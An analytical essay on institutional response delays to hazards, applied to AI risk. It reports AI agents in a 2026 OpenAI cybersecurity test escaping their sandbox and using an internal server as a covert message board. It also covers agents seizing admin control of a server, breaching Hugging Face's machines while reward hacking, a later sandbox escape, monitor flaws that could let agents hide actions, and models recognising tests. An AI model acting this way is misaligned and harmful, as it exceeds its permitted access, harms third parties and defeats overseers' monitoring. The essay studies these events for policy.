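Legal power to compel action seems to matter most, since WHO made its decisions quickly in both 2020 and 2026 but could not oblige anyone to follow them. That power is not enough unless something also forces a decision, as the EPA's inaction on CFCs before the 1984 lawsuit shows. Money also matters. The ozone treaty's fund paid to convert factories, while Tedros began the Ebola response with $3.9 million from WHO's emergency reserve.

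This ranking is a judgment, because there are only four systems to compare and they differ in many other ways. The timing is less doubtful. CFCs in the air were growing by about 5 per cent a year while negotiators drafted the ozone framework, so they increased by only about a fifth over the four years it took. WHO's members did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, almost two years after COVID-19 had begun to spread, by which time more than five million people had died.

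## How quickly has evidence of AI risk been acted on so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began shutting down the tests within six hours of the alert that led to the discovery, but its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission almost eight weeks earlier. Governments have been slower, and by late November the US Congress had passed no law in response.

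For AI, as with the Broad Street pump, the first binding measure came before official acceptance of the hazard. If the hazard is defined as AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not allow, the clear examples that researchers, including some at OpenAI, published about ten years ago can serve as the first credible warning. The first binding measure came in August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to require makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. No authoritative assessment has fully accepted the hazard, and Bengio and colleagues still considered the evidence inconclusive in early 2026. There is also no agreed measure of exposure that could show a sustained fall.

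### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools, could exploit security flaws. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to have no open connection to the internet. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents tried to find the answers online.

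OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. Around then an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

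On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After the server crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, closed the gaps they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

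Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was somewhat lucky to find out when it did. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, triggered an alert, and staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials.

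| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice forbidden internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | about 54 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
| Security alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | under 6 hours |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
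| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | OpenAI publishes its technical report, 26 August | 36 days |

Some of the 54 days look like a delay only in hindsight, since a few notes on a server in May could have seemed like a curiosity. The later decisions are harder to excuse. On 27 June the responders worked out what the agents were doing, and on 5 July they knew that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the message board was. As with the low ozone readings over Antarctica, the information existed but had not reached the people who needed it. Stopping one test would also have been cheap compared with the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the investigation's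 computing cost alone at $4 million to $15 million.

Outside reviewers have not checked the most important part of this chronology, the missed signals before 7 July. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account of the missed signals is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but it may be incomplete.

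Fifty-four days is short compared with the pace at which AI capabilities grow. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by about a third in 54 days. But the agents had live Hugging Face credentials just over three days after regaining internet access, so a response to an attack like this has to come within hours.

### The pauses

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training of the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

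New monitoring rules may matter more than the pause. Automated monitors now examine the actions and any available written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, during all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued although staff knew the alarm was real. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI thinks this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

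A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said that a new model, Astra, might reach its safety rules' "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns. (In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause.) OpenAI soon restarted its largest run, on 28 August, and announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

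Within weeks, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened sandboxes. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed what they found.

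On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those incidents may vary widely in seriousness, but they show that the July incident was clearly not isolated.

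OpenAI responded quickly after 19 July, but it is much less clear that its response has reduced the hazard. The September escape came after the first overhaul, and two months without a reported repeat would be too short to show a sustained fall in the hazard.

### Alignment failures and security failures

The July attack was partly a security failure, because agents shared a password to the package server, the server had exploitable flaws, and the network didn't block them. Better isolation would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do.

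The attack on Hugging Face was an alignment failure because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. They were cheating on a test, a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments.

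It is debatable how much this reveals about the difficulty of alignment. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting, and the attack is weak evidence that the models had any lasting aim of their own. But reward hacking has persisted through a decade of research, and OpenAI says every leading language model still does it. As models get better at hacking computers, reward hacking does more damage even if it becomes no more common.

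Astra's results are encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI built a simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks that included tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. But the simulation closely copied the July attack, so Astra might have learned to avoid that particular behaviour without becoming more trustworthy in other situations.

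The other events mainly concern security. The September escape began with a configuration error, although a model still had to exploit it. OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model could do, and much of the worry was about people misusing it.

### Laws, bills and promises

Work on the binding rules now in force began before OpenAI's disclosure in July. On 2 August 2026, 12 days after the disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and its timetable had been fixed since 2024. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent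 audits in Illinois begin in 2028.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress, 23 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Voluntary White House accord, 29 September | 70 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | New federal law on AI safety | none by late November, over 4 months |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | over 5 years |

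The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill would not have covered the July attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it. The EU's rules also exclude models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

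By late November the bill was still in committee. A rival, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on audits and incident reports, but it grew out of a draft from June, before the attack. In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three House members published an outline of another bipartisan bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). None of these had become law, and the White House accord, which AI companies signed in September, relies on their voluntary cooperation.

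The November elections could change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some of the anger was probably about electricity and land rather than rogue agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the timing of any law uncertain because the parties will share power. Lau and colleagues think the states may act first.

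### Was the July attack a warning shot?

Some people who want to stop developing more capable AI argue that a warning shot leads to prevention only if it meets several conditions. They doubt that any event will meet them all in time, so they conclude that governments should not wait for one.

| Condition | Did the July attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible | Probably, though nobody knows how much time is left |
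| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Barely. Agents stole passwords and code, and nobody was hurt |
| Sudden: people experience it as a single moment | Yes for the public, but OpenAI had seen signs since May |
| Unexpected: it changes what people believe | Partly. Researchers knew about reward hacking, but few expected agents to organise an attack |
| Attributed to AI: people blame AI for it | Yes. OpenAI confirmed it |
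| Backlash: it turns people against further development | Mixed |
| Response available: someone has a workable policy ready | Partly. OpenAI could tighten its own controls, but the first bill did not fit the incident |

The attribution condition is usually difficult to meet, since a company might never learn that a criminal had used its model. Here Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent before it knew whose it was. It is more doubtful that the incident caused a backlash. AI executives demanded more details from OpenAI, which called the incident "unprecedented" (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). But the attack was also a reason to use more AI. Hugging Face stopped it with help from a Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and OpenAI concluded that organisations need more AI in their defences.

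One could argue instead that the warning worked, since OpenAI paused training within weeks although nobody had been hurt and no new law required it to. An event does not have to frighten the public if it frightens the few companies able to act on it, and they can act much faster than Congress. This is a serious objection to the list of conditions, which fits legislation better than a company's own decisions.

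Still, OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause and when it was safe to resume. It was also responding to specific faults that engineers could fix in days or weeks. A company that found evidence of a deeper alignment problem might have to stop for much longer, without knowing how to fix it and while competitors kept training. We can infer little from the events of 2026 about whether a company would do so.

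## What can past hazards tell us about AI?

AI has a short record, so researchers have looked to older hazards for clues about how institutions will respond to it. These comparisons help only if the factors that caused or prevented delay in the past are also present for AI.

### Krakovna and Shah on COVID-19

In 2020 two AI safety researchers disagreed about what the pandemic implied for AI. Victoria Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. People often find this scenario reassuring because institutions would have time to learn.

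Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that COVID-19 had offered the advantages expected of a slow AI takeoff, and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments did not adapt what they had learned from epidemics such as SARS to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. There was enough evidence for a consensus that the threat was serious, but in March 2020 many people still compared it to flu. She thought a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

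Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor but doubted that it revealed much about AI. He argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the pandemic but would be fast enough if people had years to decide what to do about AI. He also thought the pandemic had posed many unfamiliar problems, whereas the causes of misalignment would change little as systems became more powerful, even if the effects became much worse. Developers could therefore study failures in weaker systems and prevent them in stronger ones. He said he would be pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing failures in powerful systems and then mobilising institutions quickly.

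Another researcher objected that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, and Shah conceded that the novelty of the problems did not explain the failure. Krakovna added that the shortage of protective equipment had been easy to predict. She partly accepted another criticism, that the virus had arrived too suddenly to resemble a slow takeoff. She thought the response during 2020 was a better guide to an AI transition lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 was a better guide to one lasting years.

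The faster response to the Omicron variant made Krakovna slightly more hopeful. She thought smaller AI disasters might give institutions useful practice, at least in responding to warnings similar to earlier ones. She saw less evidence that institutions were learning broader lessons. She regarded the pandemic as a warning about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because the virus might have escaped from a laboratory. Yet she knew of no significant new effort to ban such research. The United States suspended federal funding for the riskiest gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the first COVID-19 cases.

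Shah's claim about causes has held up well so far. Before the exchange, an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game had learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were also trying to get a high score. But developers had known about this problem for a decade and had not prevented it, so his hope that they would learn from weaker systems looks less well founded.

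Shah's point about time is harder to judge. Two months is short even at the recent pace of AI progress. But governments responded to COVID-19 that quickly because they were in a crisis, and Shah thought AI might never cause one. Congress has already taken more than two months to respond to the July attack.

Events in 2026 also lend some support to Krakovna's doubts about learning. OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, but in September another model escaped by a different route. Krakovna had feared that people would dismiss the risk until it was too late. That describes Congress better than OpenAI, which paused training while experts still disagreed about the wider danger.

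In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Shah still expected developers to see many problems in advance. But he considered the success of alignment methods on current models weak evidence that they would work on future ones, because people can still follow and supervise what current models do. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Shah also expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, but not governance. That brings him closer to Krakovna's worry about institutions.

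### Has anyone prepared a decade ahead?

COVID-19 showed how governments respond once a hazard has arrived. AI Impacts instead looked for people who had prepared for a severe new threat at least a decade early, with little help from other scientists and no way to check their progress. It investigated 20 cases and found no clear example.

One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, scored the cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and combined the scores in a weighted average. A high score meant that the case resembled the task of preparing for advanced AI.

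| Criterion | What earned a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a difficult forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to earlier threats did not apply | 3 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
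| Specificity | The solution had little use against anything else | 2 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |

The average score was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming warned about in 1945, scored highest at 7.11. For comparison, AI Impacts used an earlier case, the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, which scored 7.24. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored only 3.74, because the lead was already in the air and the main obstacles were political. Tobacco and CFCs were also in wide use before scientists warned about them, so we can learn little from the responses to them about preparing for a hazard that does not yet exist.

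Feedback was one of the biggest differences between the past cases and AI. The cases averaged 3.8 on that criterion and none scored above 7, which means people could nearly always learn something as they went along. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and Swiss generals planning their mountain defences could watch other countries' wars. According to AI Impacts, feedback may be so common that people preparing for AI should expect it too, or AI may be a rare exception where the first serious attempt has to work.

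AI developers get plenty of feedback from current models, which supports the first interpretation for the near future. It also helps that some developers do not try to plan a decade ahead. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his team usually looks three months to five years ahead. Neither fact shows whether feedback will remain useful when models become much more capable.

The survey's ranking deserves little weight. Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each case, and his high estimates were on average 80 per cent above his low ones. More than half of the cases could have scored higher than Szilárd's. He found the cases through web searches, colleagues' suggestions and a bounty for good leads, methods that would tend to miss obscure preparations that failed. The survey is a reasonable list of cases to study properly, but it can't show that preparing early is impossible or even rare.

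### What does tobacco imply for AI policy?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked three scholars to advise on a better approach. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), used the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet to supplement the limited evidence about AI.

Tobacco companies publicly denied what they knew about the harms of smoking until lawsuits exposed their documents. Bommasani and colleagues infer that AI developers should disclose their safety practices and test results early. They also argue that independent experts should check these disclosures, since companies can distort them. A public record of good practice could also protect careful developers in court.

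Similarly, ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, yet the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should accept simulations and tests as evidence before harm occurs. They also conclude from the internet's history that waiting can make a later remedy harder, even if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. The internet's designers built it for a small group of trusted users. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By then the internet's basic design was hard to change, and many of its weaknesses remained.

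Some reviewers objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco companies were, since many publish safety policies and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also acknowledge that one country can regulate tobacco largely within its borders, and that smokers can protect themselves by quitting, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

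Secrecy explains only part of the delay in responding to tobacco. Opening the companies' files would have exposed the deception sooner, but by 1957 governments already had enough evidence to act without those files.

The case for disclosure is stronger for AI because outsiders cannot run an unreleased model or read a company's internal records without the company's permission. Leaded petrol is a closer precedent than tobacco because the industry controlled most of the research there too.

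### Where AI differs

In some ways AI should be easier to deal with than past hazards. A few companies train the most capable models, and they can halt a training run far faster than a country can replace its power stations. Fixing a model takes longer. According to Wiblin, Shah says Google DeepMind can quickly update the filters around a model, but that changing the model itself is hard because each change may worsen something else, such as its speed or its ability in other languages.

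The number of AI developers could also grow. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that the best precedent depends on what AI turns out to require. If dangerous systems need large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, international rules like those for nuclear technology may suit them. If they are easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a better comparison.

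The benefits of AI make restraint harder. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments are unlikely to restrain AI because they could not ban gain-of-function research after the pandemic, which should have been an easy target since few people profit from it. Readers replied that bans on CFCs and chemical weapons had succeeded, but CFCs had good substitutes and chemical weapons were not very useful to major armies. Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many countries had reason to want them and few acquired them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union could press smaller states not to build nuclear weapons while keeping their own. With AI, the leading powers would have to restrain themselves, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025)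 predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify.

Progress on alignment is also harder to measure than progress on lead or ozone. A blood test shows whether a child's exposure to lead has fallen, and scientists anywhere can compare ozone readings, but alignment has no agreed unit. Researchers can count how often a model cheats on a given test, but the rate depends heavily on the setting, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Results may also become outdated quickly, because small changes in the later stages of training can greatly alter how a new version behaves. Ozone measurements from the 1970s were still useful in the 1980s because chlorine destroyed ozone in the same way every year.

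Finally, there may be no chance to correct a sufficiently bad failure. Nuclear regulators revised their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that people who worry about losing control of AI often describe that loss as irreversible. It also gives the opposing view, that most AI failures so far have been visible and allowed developers to improve. Both views can be true at different levels of capability. Shah points out that a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully, so methods that worked before that point would have to keep working after it. Reed, summarising a 2026 interview with another safety researcher, adds that existing experiments stop being informative when models surpass the people supervising them.

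### Which lessons survive?

The lessons about how organisations handle information apply best to AI, because they depend little on the type of hazard. For both the low ozone readings over Antarctica and the early signs of the July attack, the remedy was to get existing information to people who could use it, which requires no theory of alignment. Independent research is also important for AI, and the case for it is stronger where companies control access to the evidence. Legal powers prepared in advance are useful too, provided they cover systems still in testing as well as products on sale.

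The ozone treaty is a less reliable model for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for countries that would bear the costs. Governments could arrange similar help under an AI treaty, but scientists don't agree on how serious the risk is, and the most capable models have no obvious substitute.

Learning from failure remains useful as long as failures are visible and people can recover from them. Experience with COVID-19 suggests that even then people may learn only narrow lessons, so a company that has fixed one escape route should not assume it is ready for the next.

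The average delay for past hazards would not predict how long a government will take to respond to AI, because those delays reflect different laws, industries and rates of growth. They do show that officials can acknowledge a hazard long before they act on it, even when the hazard is easier to measure than misalignment.

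## When does it make sense to wait for evidence about alignment?

Waiting for evidence about alignment makes most sense when a precaution is expensive, hard to undo and quick to take later. There is little reason to delay cheap precautions, or ones that would help produce the missing evidence. The response delay always matters, because a government that needs two years to act must have its evidence at least two years before the harm becomes irreversible.

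### Why waiting can be valuable

Suppose a company can build a factory for $100 million but could never resell it. In a year it will learn whether the factory is worth $180 million or $60 million, and the two are equally likely. If it builds now, its average profit is $20 million. If it waits, it builds only after good news, so it makes $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $40 million. The extra $20 million is the option value of waiting, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. (The example ignores any income the factory would have earned in the first year.)

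Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out a version of this idea for environmental decisions in 1974. As *Metis AI* (2026) summarises it, when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to choose differently once new information arrives is valuable. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible choices too readily. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applied similar reasoning to business. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), this research implies that a firm should usually want more than a positive expected return before committing.

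The same reasoning applies to alignment, because researchers will probably know more in two years about which safety methods work, and a law passed today could require the wrong ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, lists some early mistakes of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and keep running without human help would need stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that the abilities it had specified did not justify them. It also found that requiring thorough tests every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A company can correct such mistakes in a year, but a legislature might take much longer.

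Option value is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to reverse, which is not always the safety measure. Arrow and Fisher were writing about preserving natural areas, where developing the land was the irreversible step, so their argument favoured restraint. With AI, the step that is harder to reverse may more often be releasing a model than adopting a safety rule. A legislature can repeal a rule, but a company cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the settings it learned in training.

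*Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that waiting only counts as an option if whoever is waiting has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision to make at the end. A government that lacks the power to act on the evidence when it comes does not have much of an option.

### What a slow response does to the argument

Waiting for clear evidence works only if the evidence arrives early enough that, even after the delay in responding, people can still undo the harm.

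Suppose T is six years away and the evidence is equally likely to arrive at any moment before then. If the response takes two years, the evidence has to arrive in the first four, so waiting fails in a third of cases. If the response takes six months, waiting fails in only one case in twelve.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. If it is hard, a loss of D follows unless someone takes precautions in time. The precautions cost c and always prevent the loss. Let q be the probability that a response to the evidence would come too late.

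1. Acting now costs c, whether or not alignment turns out to be hard.
2. Waiting costs nothing if alignment is easy. If it is hard, waiting costs c when the response is in time and D when it is not. The expected cost is therefore p[(1 − q)c + qD].
3. Acting now is better if c is less than p[(1 − q)c + qD], which rearranges to D > c[1 + (1 − p)/(pq)].

With a 20 per cent chance that alignment is hard, acting now is better than waiting if the loss, D, is more than 13 times the cost of precautions, c, for the two-year response, or more than 49 times c for the six-month response. If precautions cost $10 billion, the loss would have to exceed $130 billion in the first case and $490 billion in the second.

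A faster response makes waiting much more attractive, but 49 is still not a high bar for a catastrophe. Even if precautions cost $1 trillion, 49 times that is less than half of what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who thinks AI could cause a loss on that scale and still wants to wait has to reject one of the model's other assumptions, and several are open to doubt:

- The evidence is certain to arrive within six years and is never misleading.
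- Everyone knows when T is.
- Precautions cost the same now as later, and always work if they are in time.
- The loss is all or nothing, and nobody takes partial precautions while waiting.

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the loss above which acting now is better.

| Assumption | Two-year response | Six-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13c | 49c |
| 5 per cent chance that alignment is hard | 58c | 229c |
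| 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard | 4c | 13c |
| Precautions work only half the time, whenever taken | 26c | 98c |
| Harm becomes irreversible after three years, not six | 5.8c | 7.9c |

In the last row, a quick response helps very little because the evidence usually arrives too late. If evidence never arrived before the harm, the threshold would be 5c however fast the response. That is a real possibility for alignment, since some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

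Climate economists have found the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate could pass a tipping point soon.

In the model, the case for waiting is strongest when early precautions are less effective than later ones. Suppose precautions taken now would work half the time, while those designed after the evidence arrived would always work. With a two-year response, waiting prevents the loss in two-thirds of cases and acting now prevents it in half, so waiting is better no matter how large the loss is. But this assumes that acting now rules out a second attempt. If people can act now and also correct their mistakes when the evidence comes, acting now is better once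 D exceeds 28c. The risk of choosing the wrong precautions is therefore a strong argument against rules that are hard to change, but a much weaker one against rules that expire or that a regulator can revise.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Transformer reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" around that time, many of them from people who opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

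Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, set out this view in a short statement, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not understand the risks.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since the documents could help someone sue them. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine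 successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) adds that a laboratory test may not predict how a model behaves in the world, just as laboratory mice often behave differently from wild ones.

Casper's group distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The group accepts that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but considers it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information. It proposes 15 process rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the group's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them in early 2025, and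 the United States one.

Casper's group also objected that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That complaint was fair, but it does not show that the researchers' argument was wrong.

Bommasani and 19 other scholars returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025 and put much more emphasis on producing evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. He also pointed out that economic policy relies on forecasts, so evidence need not be of harm that has already happened. The scholars wanted companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, outsiders to test models before release, and the law to protect researchers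 who test them in good faith.

The two groups now agree on most of what governments should do first. Their proposals would make the evidence arrive sooner (an earlier E), which can help even more than responding faster (a shorter L). In the example where the response takes two years, waiting would never fail if better testing guaranteed the evidence within four years.

They still disagree about how much evidence should justify a substantive limit, such as a ban on training a certain kind of model. The phrase "high evidentiary standard" does not settle this, because it leaves out the size of the loss and the speed of the response. A 20 per cent chance of disaster would fail most standards of proof, but in the example it can easily justify acting now.

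Critics say process rules burden developers and could lead to heavier regulation. Casper's group answers that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if lawmakers later go further because of what they learn, the information has served its purpose. The first reply is weaker, because a small developer may have made no such promises. Neither reply addresses the risk that companies will produce documents that comply with the rules but reveal little. To prevent this, the group proposes letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, but none of the seven jurisdictions it examined had adopted that idea.

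### Can a promise made in advance shorten the response?

A trigger commitment is meant to shorten L, the delay between evidence and response, by settling the response before the evidence arrives. It can also help people who disagree about the risk to reach a deal, because someone who expects the evidence never to arrive gives up little by promising to act on it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was among the clearest examples in AI of committing in advance to a response. If a model reached a specified ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

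The first promise worked fairly well. Anthropic had described the next set of safeguards in detail, and it applied them in May 2025. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that preparing for the threshold had pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own (Anthropic, 2026).

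Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in that rewrite, 29 months after making it, and gave three reasons. First, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the US government had not moved towards regulation as Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

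Ambiguous evidence is a poor reason to drop a trigger, because a company can decide in advance what to do when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic had done this with the earlier safeguards, which it applied without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. It could do so because the safeguards were a relatively small burden, whereas a long pause would have been a much larger one.

Competition is a better reason. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. That may well be right, although Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage, and competition was always likely to do that.

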